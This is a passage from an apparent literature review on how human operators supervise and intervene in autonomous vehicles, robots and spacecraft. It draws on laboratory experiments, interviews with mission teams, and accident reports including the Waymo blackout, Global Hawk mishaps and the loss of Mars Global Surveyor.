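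The researchers attribute the slower recovery partly to poorer situation awareness, but their measurements give this explanation little support. The screen froze three times in each run, and participants answered questions about the plant. They averaged 5.81 out of 6 on questions about recent events at the manual level and 5.73 at the automatic level. Scores on questions about which readings were out of range at that moment were lowest at the manual level. Some of the delay could have arisen because participants had to override an automatic pump before adjusting its flow after a fault, whereas they could adjust a manually controlled pump directly.

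These results don't favour manual control for a long mission. In the minute before a change of order, the process was out of range for 5.9 seconds at the manual level and 0.2 seconds at the automatic level, a difference of 5.7 seconds in favour of full automation. In the minute after a fault, full automation spent 10.9 seconds longer out of range than manual control. On these figures, full automation does better overall unless the minutes after faults make up more than about a third of the mission. But shutdowns after a fault were about twice as common with full automation as with manual control, and a shutdown matters even when a few seconds out of range would not. The survey team would do better to keep the automation and make its faults less harmful, for instance by having the vehicle hold a safe depth whenever a pump or sensor behaves oddly.

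Practice also reduced the average time out of range after a fault, from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth. Times differed more between participants than between levels of automation, ranging from 2 seconds for the best participant to 35 for the worst. These results suggest that regular fault drills and some care in choosing who works the night shift could matter as much as the choice of automation level.

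### Novices and experts in a tunnel

An operator can also do harm by stepping in at the wrong time or in the wrong way. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Of these participants, 11 were novices, 11 had some knowledge of robotics or AI, and five were experienced, with up to five years' use of the simulator. Everyone saw the same recorded run for each tunnel, in which the robot got stuck or took a poor route. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by setting a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much of the tunnel the robot would have explored.

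Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, usually because the robot had stopped, come close to an obstacle or returned to an area it had already covered. More experienced people gave it time to recover on its own. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was against a wall, because it sometimes found a solution in that time. When experienced people did step in, they directed the robot away from the trouble. Less experienced people often gave it a direction that led to a detour, and in one tunnel they sent it into a narrow passage.

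After an intervention by an intermediate or experienced participant, the robot covered significantly more ground than it did alone. After an intervention by a novice, it did not, and some novices made it do worse. Novices were nevertheless as confident as the experienced people, rating themselves 7.0 out of 10 against 6.8. Intermediates rated themselves at 4.2. (Eight of the 27 left this question out.)

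The analysis treats each person's four runs as if they came from different people, so the differences are less certain than they look. The rules may also have exaggerated the harm of acting early, because each run ended with the first intervention. A novice who sent the robot the wrong way had no chance to notice and correct the mistake, whereas a real operator could do so within seconds. A survey operator would have to wait until the next contact to correct a mistake, but that wait also gives the vehicle the time that novices tended not to give the robot.

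In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better alone than with help. It didn't get stuck there, but near the end of the run it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few people recognized and corrected the mistake. Most participants were watching for a robot in difficulty, and this one was moving normally.

### Waiting for a request

Most of the 27 participants said they would prefer the robot to ask explicitly for help. Jiang and colleagues describe this preference as particularly strong among novices, but also report that expertise had no significant effect on it. No robot in the experiment asked for help, so participants were predicting what they would like, and the result doesn't show whether such requests would improve their performance.

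*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compared letting a person or a robot decide when to switch between manual and autonomous driving. Participants shared control of the robot in a simulated office while doing a second task. When the robot decided, people worked more efficiently and with less effort, but had poorer situation awareness.

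Requests for help therefore suit an operator who has other work, provided the system can recognize when it is in trouble. Neither the robot in the long tunnel nor the survey vehicle after the gas-seep report on day 14 would have had a reason to ask for help, because nothing in their own readings was wrong. The team could add a daily check that doesn't depend on the vehicle, in which the operator compares the plan for the next 24 hours with what the institute currently wants. This takes a few minutes and recovers some of the awareness that people lose when they only answer questions.

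### A missing amber light

People who monitor automated road vehicles often have to decide whether a stopped vehicle is stuck or waiting. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, asked 24 people to watch three, five, seven and nine vehicles in separate 15-minute trials. Each vehicle appeared as a video with a coloured border, a timer showing how long it had been stopped, and a short message such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights". When participants thought a vehicle needed help, they passed it to an imaginary second operator.

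The border normally turned amber once a vehicle had stood still for ten seconds. In each trial, the researchers left out the amber for one vehicle's final event. Without it, people called for help significantly more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help. The researchers had expected people to overlook more vehicles that needed help.

Bogg and Birrell think that people feel a growing pressure to act while a vehicle stands still, and that the amber border relieved this pressure by showing that the vehicle had detected the stop. The instructions to participants suggest a simpler explanation. Green meant that the vehicle had classified itself as not stationary, and amber meant that it had stopped, but probably only for a while. If the border stayed green while the video and timer showed the vehicle standing still, the border was plainly wrong. It was reasonable to call for help, even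 if the vehicle later turned out to be waiting for a passenger.

Either way, the amber border reassured operators instead of warning them, and they made fewer necessary calls as well as fewer unnecessary ones. Designers should therefore test an alert both on cases that need a call and on cases that don't. If the survey vehicle reports "noise detected, within expected range", operators will probably rerun fewer good survey lines but also miss a few bad ones.

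Longer stops were more likely to lead to a call for help (a correlation of 0.83). Stops for passengers getting in or out caused more than half of the unnecessary calls. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and participants complained that they couldn't tell whether boarding was progressing. A timer on its own makes a long wait look like a fault. Participants suggested adding a camera inside the vehicle or more messages about the passengers. On the survey, "holding for a ship, expected to clear by 14:00" would similarly be more useful to an operator than "stationary for 50 minutes".

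More messages aren't always better, though. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, the main study behind these results, operators said that too many became distracting, according to Coventry University. People also differ in what catches their eye. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) recorded people's gaze as they watched two robots on video, and found that participants shared some patterns but varied in others. A display that is obvious to one operator may therefore not work for another.

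The written messages had the strongest effect. People intervened 92 per cent of the time when a vehicle's message asked them to, and left the vehicle alone 94 per cent of the time when it didn't. The second figure mostly covers vehicles that needed no help, so it doesn't measure how often people would help one that should have asked. Still, people closely followed what the system reported about itself, at least for 15 minutes.

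### Setting an alarm for a month

Over weeks, people's willingness to respond will depend on how often the alarms are false. As an invented example, suppose the survey vehicle checks itself for serious faults once a minute, or 43,200 times in 30 days. Three faults occur, the software catches 95 per cent of them, and one check in 1,000 raises a false alarm. The operators can expect about 43 false alarms and fewer than three true ones, so only about one alarm in 16 is real. In a one-hour trial of the same software with a single staged fault, about 94 per cent of alarms would be real. An experiment of that length can't show how false alarms would affect the people on the survey, and alerts in service are a better guide.

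A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Suppose the team lowers the false-alarm rate to one check in 10,000, and the software then catches only 80 per cent of faults:

| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 30 days | 43 | 4 |
| Missed faults, on average | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 6% | 36% |

If every false alarm brings the vehicle to the surface and wastes an hour, the strict threshold saves about 39 hours of surveying and misses 0.45 more faults. The strict threshold is worthwhile only if a missed fault does less harm than losing 39 ÷ 0.45, or about 86, hours of surveying. A blurred sonar image would do much less harm than that, but the team could lose the whole vehicle to a leak, so they should set a separate threshold for each kind of fault.

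The calculation doesn't account for how 43 false alarms would affect the operator. An operator who has found nothing wrong the first 20 times will probably check the next alarm less carefully, so the sensitive threshold may catch fewer faults than the table shows. Mkrtchyan and colleagues' chimes had a related weakness, because the laboratory scheduled them in advance, regardless of what the vehicles or the students were doing. The researchers suggest linking future alerts to the operator's behaviour or the state of the mission. For the survey, the simplest version is an alarm that repeats only if nobody has opened the report.

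### From hours to weeks

The longest sessions in these experiments lasted four hours. Participants in the Idaho study each spent ten hours on it over five days. Drone crews work shifts of up to 12 hours, and an air force officer told MIT News that a single surveillance mission can last for months.

Short trials can still reveal problems that would persist on a long mission. If soldiers start missing symbols within half an hour, a longer shift is unlikely to improve their accuracy. Short trials are much weaker evidence that a problem won't occur, because one that doesn't appear in 15 minutes could easily appear in a week. The trends they record can't simply be extrapolated either. Accuracy in the soldiers' quiet session fell for half an hour and then levelled off at about 80 per cent, but no experiment measured whether it stayed there into a third week.

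The half-hour limit applies to people who watch continuously, whereas a survey operator reads a short report and works out what has happened since the last one. None of these experiments included a handover, and all of them let participants see the system's current state. They are a better guide to supervising a drone over a live video link than to supervising a vehicle that reports four times a day.

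Familiarity with the system seems to have two opposite effects. Idaho's participants were still getting better at handling faults on the fourth day, while the MIT students were already paying less attention in their second session. A survey operator in week three might recover quickly from a fault but take longer to notice it. The balance could also depend on the operator's prior experience. Nearly everyone in these experiments was new to the system, and the five experienced people in the tunnel study behaved differently from the novices. Students and laboratory staff are reasonable substitutes for a team's new recruits but poor ones for operators who have worked several missions.

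This work leaves Bainbridge's second claim, that operators lose skills they don't use, largely untested. Each of Idaho's participants met about 32 faults in a little over five hours of scored running. At that rate, the month-long survey would have 4,320 faults, but its real operators might not meet any. The Idaho results show that people improve with practice, but not how fast they forget. To find out, researchers could train people to a fixed standard, have them supervise a simulated survey for three weeks, and stage a fault on day 20. Only half the participants would practise on faults every week. Four ten-minute contacts a day would take up only 40 minutes of each person's day.

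## Studies with spacecraft and vehicle operators

Light takes about four hours to reach Neptune, so an operator who sends a question to a spacecraft there waits at least eight hours for the answer. By then, a close flyby of one of Neptune's moons may be over. Operators therefore have to tell the spacecraft in advance what they want done, and work out afterwards what it did and why. People who run real missions know more about this work than the students and laboratory staff in most experiments, but researchers have studied them mainly through interviews and mock-ups.

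How operators can respond depends heavily on the type of mission. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2022) explain in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* that operators can control some Earth satellites almost as if with a joystick. A Mars lander with a problem typically stops and waits for help. A spacecraft on a flyby can't stop, so a slow response may lose the mission.

Deep-space missions are normally planned far ahead. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Cassini team planned the spacecraft's path around Saturn ten years before the main mission and drafted its commands two years before. Timed commands make a spacecraft fairly easy to check, because engineers can predict its condition closely and compare the prediction with the data it sends back, but such commands don't suit events that nobody can schedule.

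### Planning for a plume on Triton

Triton, Neptune's largest moon, has plumes of gas and dust that rise from its surface. Castano and her colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) imagined a spacecraft that detects a plume while mapping Triton. The spacecraft has no time to ask anyone what to do, so it has to turn its cameras and spectrometer towards the plume on its own, then rearrange the remaining mapping to lose as little coverage as possible.

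They propose that the team on Earth prepare for this in the first four of these steps and use the fifth to find out what happened:

1. Scientists enter goals. One goal might be to watch a particular spot on Triton, and another to photograph it in detail if a plume appears there. The team ranks the goals and defines progress, for instance by counting each plume as a tenth of a ten-plume target. It also enters probabilities for what it doesn't know, such as whether a camera will reset itself.
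2. A copy of the onboard planner tries out the goals on the ground in the most likely circumstances, and the team looks for conflicts.
3. The team runs anything from a handful to hundreds of thousands of simulations, with different random values for the uncertain quantities. The software groups similar results into clusters and shows how often each combination of goals succeeds.
4. The team changes the ranking, relaxes a limit or drops a goal, and simulates again. Once satisfied, it sends the goals to the spacecraft, which makes its own schedule.
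5. When data come back, operators look for the cluster that matches them best. They then trace the spacecraft's decisions to the goals, priorities and sensor readings behind them.

In Miller's terms, the team delegates both by goal and by policy. Teams that write timed commands have to cut their list of observations until everything fits. Under the JPL workflow, a team can ask for more than the spacecraft can do, because the ranking determines which tasks the spacecraft drops. The task editor also records who wrote each task, so a later shift would know whom to ask about it.

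Explaining the spacecraft's decisions is harder than checking a list of commands. Castano and colleagues point out that a small change in the spacecraft or its surroundings can lead to a very different schedule that still does what the team wanted. The planner can also make a fault harder to notice by working around it. If a battery weakens, for example, the planner may move tasks to times when there is enough power and still complete them all, so operators would notice the problem only by looking at the battery data.

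A report of no plume is also ambiguous. The site may have been quiet, or the detection threshold may be too high, and the spacecraft can't send home every image for a person to check. Castano and colleagues propose combining results from several observations to estimate how likely each explanation is. As an invented example, suppose that each site has a 60 per cent chance of an active plume, that a working detector finds 90 per cent of active plumes, and that there is a 5 per cent chance that the threshold is too high for the detector to find any. If the detector never reports a plume that isn't there, one negative report raises the chance of a bad threshold to only about 10 per cent. Five negative reports from separate sites raise it to about 72 per cent, and the team should then ask for some images.

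The researchers had built only part of the simulator, and the screens were mock-ups. They deferred the tools for explaining predictions and suggesting changes. In 2022, JPL was still discussing whether other projects would use the system.

The STARS interface for inspection satellites uses a similar idea on a smaller scale. An operator enters a preference, such as saving time or fuel, and compares the predicted trajectories for several courses of action. Hobbs and colleagues say research is still needed to show whether this improves situation awareness or helps operators judge when to trust the system.

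### Three days with mock-ups

Six people tried out JPL's mock-ups. Four worked on flight projects: a scientist, an instrument engineer, a mission planner and a data management engineer. The other two, a scientist and an autonomy engineer, belonged to the research team and already knew the scenario. Over three days, the six acted as an operations team, choosing goals, then simulating and sending them, and finally analysing the returned data.

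At the start, participants learned that earlier data showed an unexpected plume. Following it up would conflict with the existing plan, and the plume might have stopped by the next flyby, so the facilitators guided them towards a goal that applied only if the plume was still active. In the script, the spacecraft found the plume, but because its camera reset, it captured only the lower-priority feature from the original plan. The researchers added the reset to see whether participants would still trust the system, though their findings include no measure of trust.

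The participants generally completed their tasks. They liked to start with a summary of all the outcomes, then open one cluster to see where a plan nearly ran out of time or power. They used the clusters again to interpret the returned data. One spacecraft engineer thought that, before the full records arrived, a matching cluster could suggest what the planner had chosen.

Some scientists wanted detailed predictions sooner. They had begun with rough estimates and the assumption that the spacecraft could not make all three observations they wanted, but 10,000 later simulations gave a 2 per cent chance that it could. One scientist said a real team might have gone through "a lot of arguments and drama for nothing". That seems too strong, because in the other 98 per cent of cases the team's ranking of the observations still affects which one is lost.

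The probabilities also affected how people negotiated. When one scientist agreed to a new observation, the chance of completing their own fell from almost 100 per cent to 70 per cent. The scientist felt this had compromised their observation, although it was still likely to happen. The group discussed several solutions, including relaxing the plan without using autonomy. Some scientists also objected that the predictions came from models of places that people know very little about.

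That objection is serious. If the 70 per cent figure came from 10,000 simulations, its random error was only about half a percentage point, but it could still be badly wrong if the inputs were. Suppose the spacecraft loses the older observation whenever the plume is active. The 70 per cent figure then comes entirely from a guess that the plume has a 30 per cent chance of being active. If the true chance is 60 per cent, the older observation will succeed only 40 per cent of the time. An interface should therefore show which guesses affect a prediction most, so that the scientists can debate them.

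The autonomy engineer said the team no longer argued about which observations to include, only how to rank them, because nobody knows where the cut-off will be until the spacecraft runs the plan. This account of how the work would change is plausible, but it comes from one of the two people on the research team.

Castano and colleagues tested the tools in one fairly simple scenario, with one round of sending and receiving, and did not compare them with existing tools. The trial therefore can't show that the tools are suitable for operating autonomous spacecraft, as they conclude. A facilitator also operated the screens at the participants' request, which encouraged participants to say what information they wanted and why, but meant they never had to find it without help.

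Early trials are more useful for improving a design than for proving that it works. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that later versions of the same test set-up can also train operators. The JPL trial identified a specific improvement, and the researchers planned to provide better predictions from the start. They also planned trials with larger plans, conflicting science goals and several rounds of communication. Some of those trials should return data that match none of the clusters, because a team can't anticipate every scenario, as Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues (2022) accept in *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft*.

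### How Mars teams work out what they want

Mars rover teams negotiate their intent every working day. In *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten people who had worked on the Curiosity rover, six of whom had also worked on Perseverance. Seven of the ten were veterans of Mars missions.

The teams first set milestones for the next two or three months, then choose likely observations for the next three to five Martian days, and then write an exact plan, often for a single day. Scientists start with rough estimates of what they could observe and how much power and time they will have. They revise their requests as engineers simulate the options and new data arrive. Chan and colleagues conclude that scientists gradually come to understand their own intent by comparing possible plans and talking to one another.

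Intermediaries keep these conversations going. Some update colleagues who were absent or have just joined, some translate between scientists and engineers, and others keep everyone to the deadline. One operator described putting a lot of thought into turning the science into a statement of intent that engineers would understand. The missions created specific roles for this work months after operations began, when it became clear that they needed better coordination.

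Translating between groups accounted for 40 per cent of the quotations the researchers classified, more than any other kind of work. The percentages would fit a total of 89 quotations, 36 of them about translation. But seven of the ten interviewees had coordinating roles, so it isn't surprising that they talked about coordination. The interviews are good evidence that people do this work, but not of how much each kind contributes to a mission.

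One operator said that everybody should have had a voice by the time the plan is ready, and an objective function would miss this purpose of planning. A scientist who loses an observation today may accept the decision because colleagues listened and tomorrow's plan could include it. A list of priorities shows whose observation was dropped, but not why that scientist accepted the decision. If the spacecraft later applies the same ranking in different circumstances, the scientist may no longer agree with it.

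Chan and colleagues expect operators to trust an autonomous system more if it assesses risks accurately, explains them clearly to the people who need to know, and takes account of the wider mission. They also want software to simplify the intermediaries' work so that the mission doesn't depend on one expert in autonomy. They based these recommendations on how people work with one another and did not test whether operators would trust such a system more.

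They also criticize what they call a common assumption in automated planning research, that people can formulate their intent perfectly in advance. They name no paper that claims this outright, and JPL's work on Neptune doesn't claim it either, since its proposed workflow revises the goals between flybys. Vaquero and colleagues say that people may be unable to state formally what they want or to understand all the trade-offs, and that priorities usually emerge in team discussions. The agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than it might seem, because all the research groups included JPL staff, and Scott Davidoff worked on both the Neptune trial and the Mars interviews.

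The disagreement is therefore about how much a team can settle before each transmission. Between transmissions, the spacecraft needs a rule for every choice it faces, such as whether to interrupt the mapping for a plume. A complete ranking of priorities provides a rule even for cases nobody has discussed, so the spacecraft may follow a preference that nobody holds. The team could reduce this risk by marking which priorities it has discussed and which are provisional. When a decision depends on a provisional priority, the spacecraft could choose the option that is easier to reverse.

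The Mars interviews can't show how much intent a team could write down if it had to. Rover operators can usually revise their plan within a few days, so they have little reason to settle next month's choices now. Researchers could test this by asking a team to rank its goals for the coming month and then putting the list away. At the end of the month, they could count how many of the team's decisions the list would have predicted.

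### When stepping in is the risk

For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams of the Colorado School of Mines interviewed five space industry professionals, each from a different company, about how much autonomy robots should have. Most were engineers who had moved into management, and one had been a spacecraft operator. The interviews took place in November 2023 and lasted between 30 minutes and an hour.

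Several worried that people would make worse decisions than the system. One didn't want operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire" and using up the propellant. Another worked for a company that had included an abort button to make people trust its system, even though pressing it at the wrong time could increase the danger. In a third case, designers gave astronauts something to do during a task that didn't need them, so that they would feel involved.

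An abort button can therefore increase trust without making a mission safer. Ordering the survey vehicle to surface at once could bring it up under a ship. Smith and colleagues recommend letting people check the system's decisions while limiting direct intervention to cases that need it. They also suggest having the system check people's decisions, particularly when the operator is under pressure or has less information than the system. The shore software could, for example, show nearby ships before it sends the order to surface.

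The participants disagreed about whether autonomy saves money. One said that developing it was like spending $100 to save a nickel, while another expected it to pay off heavily later. Both could be right about different projects. The break-even model can count missions as well as days. If a feature takes 10,000 hours to develop and saves 2,000 hours per mission, it breaks even after five missions, so developing it would save time for a company building 50 satellites but not for one building a single probe. Some missions need the feature whatever it costs. One participant described operations that last a few minutes on a spacecraft whose signals are delayed by an hour or more, which is too long for operators on the ground to intervene.

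Keeping people available to intervene is also expensive. One participant noted that a company has to hire and train staff who rarely need to intervene, a practical version of the problem Bainbridge described. Another planned to rely heavily on human control in a first mission and use the data to automate more of later ones. This is like starting a survey with brief settings and writing better ones after a few days, except that the learning takes a whole mission.

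Five participants are too few to represent the industry, and these five mostly decide how much autonomy to build. Only one had worked as a spacecraft operator, so the group's distrust of operators may partly reflect their own roles. Smith and colleagues recommend including more operators in future studies. Asking those operators about the same abort button would be useful.

### Asking drone crews about future work

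Cook and Smallman's 27 participants had much more experience running vehicles, and all but one had worked as a vehicle operator, sensor operator or mission commander. Cook and Smallman interviewed them in stages over four months in 2012. The first six corrected a chart of the tasks involved in monitoring a mission. Another 13, from a commercial drone company, marked how people and automation shared those tasks and how they should share them in about 20 years. The other eight, who were Air Force trainers, then said what information a future supervisor would need about problems the software detects.

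The 13 participants used coloured highlighters to mark each task on a five-step scale from fully human to fully autonomous, with management by consent and management by exception in between. For current systems, they marked most tasks as fully human, including all of the mission commander's. For future systems, they wanted automation to do much more of the detecting and assessing. They expected people to remain more involved in choosing a course of action, in the mission commander's work, and in decisions with serious consequences.

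The interviewers had partly suggested this answer. Before the exercise, they told participants that a human supervisor would always be critical and that automation should assist people rather than replace them. They also gave them criteria for allocating tasks, including how serious a failure would be. The participants' choices are a reasonable starting point for design, but they aren't independent evidence that people must keep these decisions.

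The accounts of existing equipment are more convincing. Operators wrote on their screens with dry-erase markers to highlight important readings or record starting values for later comparison. One participant said it felt as if 90 per cent of training was about workarounds. Pilots of the Reaper, a large military drone, could get the same altitude alert for two reasons. Either the aircraft was temporarily giving priority to speed and would correct its altitude by itself, or a control lever was in the wrong position and the problem would continue until the pilot moved it. The pilot had to check several other displays to find out which.

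Cook and Smallman want displays that show trends, so operators can deal with a problem before it triggers an alert. The trainers wanted to see a problem's type and severity immediately, but were willing to look up its expected duration and the exact readings. On the survey, the first line of the report might therefore read "battery use rising, may affect trip home", and operators could click to see the hourly figures. A starting value written on the screen in marker pen also helps the next shift, but it can be wiped off, so the interface should let operators save such notes.

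The researchers didn't ask participants which displays they would like, because earlier work had shown that people's intuitions about displays are often poor. They also acknowledge that today's operators can't know exactly what a future supervisor's job will involve. Their interviews didn't cover mission planning, so they reveal little about how drone crews would state their intent before a flight. Interviewing operators about workarounds in planning software might be a good place to start, since they can describe what they already do to make a plan express their intent.

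## Operating records and accident reports

Records of real missions can show which settings operators used and what resulted months later, while interviews capture what operators remember and think worth mentioning. Most of these records come either from the organization that runs the system, which has an interest in making the system look good, or from investigators brought in after something has gone wrong.

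### Four tones from Deep Space 1

Distant spacecraft usually report through the large antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network, which many missions share. Deep Space 1, a probe launched in 1998 to try out new technology, tested a much shorter kind of report. JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations* explains that software on board works out the spacecraft's overall health and then sends one of four radio tones to show how urgently the spacecraft needs contact. Small antennas with cheap receivers can pick up the tones, which leaves the large antennas free for other missions until somebody needs the details.

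A choice among four tones carries only two bits of information. On the survey, the tones might mean "all well", "call when convenient", "call within a day" and "emergency". The operators would have far less to read, but somebody would have to decide carefully before launch which readings produce which tone. The operators would also have to decide how often to listen. If they listen every Monday, they won't hear about a Tuesday fault for six days, so the gap between checks has to be shorter than the time a serious fault takes to become irreversible.

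An "all well" tone means only that the software has found nothing outside its limits, so if a limit is badly chosen, the tone can continue for months despite a fault. Silence is also hard to interpret because it could come from a dead spacecraft, a broken radio or an antenna pointing the wrong way.

The designers hoped that missions could share operators or call them in on demand. The person who answers an emergency tone might then know very little about the spacecraft.

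The *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Report* lists beacon monitoring among twelve technologies that the probe validated in flight. That is good evidence that the signalling works, but a test of the equipment can't show how well a shared team would respond to its first emergency tone after two quiet years.

### Perseverance's working day

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, has an onboard planner that can reschedule its activities during the day. Under a fixed timetable, engineers have to allow generous time for every activity. If a drive that usually takes two hours has a three-hour slot, the rover may sit awake and idle for an hour, using battery power. With the planner, the team sends a list of activities with their priorities and limits, and the software works out the timing. When a drive finishes early, the planner can start the next activity or let the rover sleep.

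The mission's engineers report that onboard planning saves energy, which leaves more time for driving and collecting samples. Energy savings are a sensible measure for a rover with limited power, but they don't show whether the planner saves the team work. Writing priorities and limits could take longer than writing a timetable. The team also learns what the rover did, and in what order, only when the data come back, and its main chance to intervene is the next plan it sends.

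Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) give the most recent account of the rover's driving, covering its climb onto the rim of Jezero Crater and the ground beyond between September 2024 and December 2025. The rover crossed steep, fractured slopes with higher tolerances for tilt and slip, and a software update improved its autonomous navigation. Better driving over this period is therefore weak evidence for the onboard planner, which is a different part of the software. The account does show that a long mission may need to adjust its limits as the ground changes, since tolerances that suit a flat crater floor can be too strict for a steep rim.

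In December 2025 the team also tried automating the planning done before a drive. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, a generative AI system analyzed images and slope data from orbit, marked hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a route with waypoints for two drives. Because this planning happened on Earth, engineers could test the commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them, whereas they can't check each choice the onboard planner makes on Mars before the rover acts on it.

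### A queue of driverless cars

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The cars could also ask a person to confirm that a choice was safe, a form of management by consent. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

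The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent a burst of confirmation requests that created a backlog. Some answers came so late that waiting cars added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Fan-out and the usual queueing formulas assume that systems need help independently of one another, but in a blackout many cars need help at once. Suppose ten people answer requests and each request takes 30 seconds. They can handle 20 requests a minute, so hardly any car has to wait when five arrive each minute. If a blackout raises the rate to 40, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute and reaches 300 after 15 minutes. A car that joins it then will wait 15 minutes.

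The rule for when to ask, p × L > c, also needs a change here, because the burden of asking, c, rises as the queue grows. A car that uses a value of c from a quiet day will ask too often during a blackout. Most of the questions also have much the same answer, so a person who confirms 300 times that the lights are out is repeating one useful decision.

According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, some of the taxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. A better display would map the requests and group them by likely cause, so that one person could deal with a whole street.

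Waymo eventually stepped in at that scale. After city officials urged residents to stay off the streets, it paused the service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It could presumably have paused the service when the queue began to grow. The company doesn't say how many requests it received, how many people were answering or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't judge how much an earlier pause would have helped. The figure of 7,000 signals is also incomplete, because it comes without the number of crossings where a car got stuck.

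Afterwards, Waymo began giving the whole fleet information about regional outages so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. This follows Herrmann's advice to reconfigure a system when people keep making the same intervention, and it should reduce requests when they would otherwise bunch together. However, one bad rule or false outage report could mislead many cars at once. Waymo described the change within days of the blackout, too early to report how it worked in another one.

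### A taxi speed in a backup plan

The Global Hawk is a large uncrewed US military aircraft that flies a whole mission, including taxiing, take-off and landing, from a preloaded plan. Planners needed three to five weeks to write and check each plan. On 6 December 1999, one had a temperature problem in its electronics bay and returned early to Edwards Air Force Base in California. It landed safely, but when the crew ordered it to taxi, it accelerated, failed to make a turn and ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* put the damage at more than $5 million.

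Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, traces the speed to the planning software's rule for descents. If two successive waypoints differed in altitude by more than a certain amount, the software set the speed between them to 155 knots (287 kilometres an hour). Its developers didn't foresee that two points on the ground could differ by that much, so the software put a descent speed into a taxi route, and the crew didn't know it was there.

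A RAND study of the test programme, *Innovative Development*, explains why nobody caught the error. Air traffic at Edwards forced the aircraft to use a secondary contingency plan whose taxi commands nobody had validated. (Williams says the aircraft landed at an alternate airport, but the Air Force's findings also place the accident at Edwards.) The planning system had to work with Air Force software that wasn't built for long missions with hundreds of waypoints. Staff were preparing five or more missions at a time, and members of the squadron that helped them said afterwards that they had expected planning to break down.

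The best chance to step in came weeks before the flight, when someone could have simulated the backup plan or set a taxi speed that no plan could exceed. Either check would have cost little compared with the repair. During the flight, the crew had a poor view of what the aircraft was about to do. Its status reports were in hexadecimal code and showed no trends. If the crew had seen the next leg's speed before ordering the aircraft to taxi, they would have had a last chance to step in, but once it was accelerating they probably had only seconds. The programme later changed how it validated plans and stopped flight tests until March 2000.

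Eight months before the taxi accident, the same programme had lost another Global Hawk when officials at the Nellis test range in Nevada transmitted a flight-termination code as a test, unaware that the aircraft was flying over a neighbouring range. The aircraft, which had no pilot aboard to question the order, responded as designed and was destroyed before anyone on the ground could cancel it.

A later accident report shows that backup plans remained a weak point. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the report found that if planners don't enter a diversion airfield as a waypoint the pilot can select, the pilot has to land the Global Hawk manually, which pilots don't learn to do. The pilot's nominal power to intervene is then of little use, because it depends on a waypoint that planners left out.

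### A correction sent to the wrong address

NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor, after ten years of operation and four mission extensions, because of an attempt to clean up the spacecraft's settings. *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by a NASA internal review board, traces the loss to a parameter that set where the main antenna would point in an emergency. The spacecraft stored a copy of the parameter for each of its two redundant control systems. In September 2005, operators updated the copies at different times and entered the number with slightly different precision.

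The difference was too small to matter, but a later readout of the spacecraft's memory revealed it, and in June 2006 the team set out to make the copies match. It sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses. This switched off the limits on how far a solar panel could turn and corrupted the antenna's emergency direction. Nothing visible happened for five months. Then, on 2 November, the faults combined:

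1. Routine commands to turn the solar panels, meant to control the spacecraft's temperature, drove one of them against its mechanical stop.
2. The fault-protection software treated the panel as stuck and turned the spacecraft to an emergency orientation, with one battery facing the Sun.
3. The battery overheated. The power software took the heat as a sign of overcharging and cut off its charge early on each orbit.
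4. The other battery couldn't support the spacecraft alone, and both ran down, probably within 12 hours.
5. The antenna, following the corrupted direction, pointed away from Earth, so controllers couldn't find out about the heat or the failing power.

After the trouble began, controllers had one scheduled contact, which lasted 13 minutes. Many alarms indicated that a panel drive had stuck and that the spacecraft had switched to its backup. The readings also showed the panel turning freely on the backup, and nothing suggested immediate danger. The team called in the right engineers at once, but two hours later the main receivers detected no signal. Mars was then on the far side of the Sun, about 20 minutes away by radio, so even a command sent in the first minute would have arrived after the contact ended.

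The team therefore had five months, from June to November, in which to step in. A full memory readout had revealed the harmless difference in precision, and another after the June correction could have revealed the serious error. The board found that the team had followed its procedures but that the procedures were inadequate. It wanted periodic reviews to check that control settings still suited the spacecraft. It also noted that NASA had cut staff and budgets during the extensions, as is usual on long missions. It judged that such cuts can increase risk but found no direct evidence that they had caused this loss.

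The case complicates the break-even model, which includes the hours a reconfiguration takes but not the chance that the change itself does damage. For the survey, suppose that one settings change in 500 goes badly wrong and takes 200 hours to repair. This adds an average of 0.4 hours to each change, about as much as one or two interventions. The risk is worth accepting for a rule that saves hours of work, but not for a correction that only makes two numbers look the same. Reading settings back after each change, however, can expose an error without adding one.

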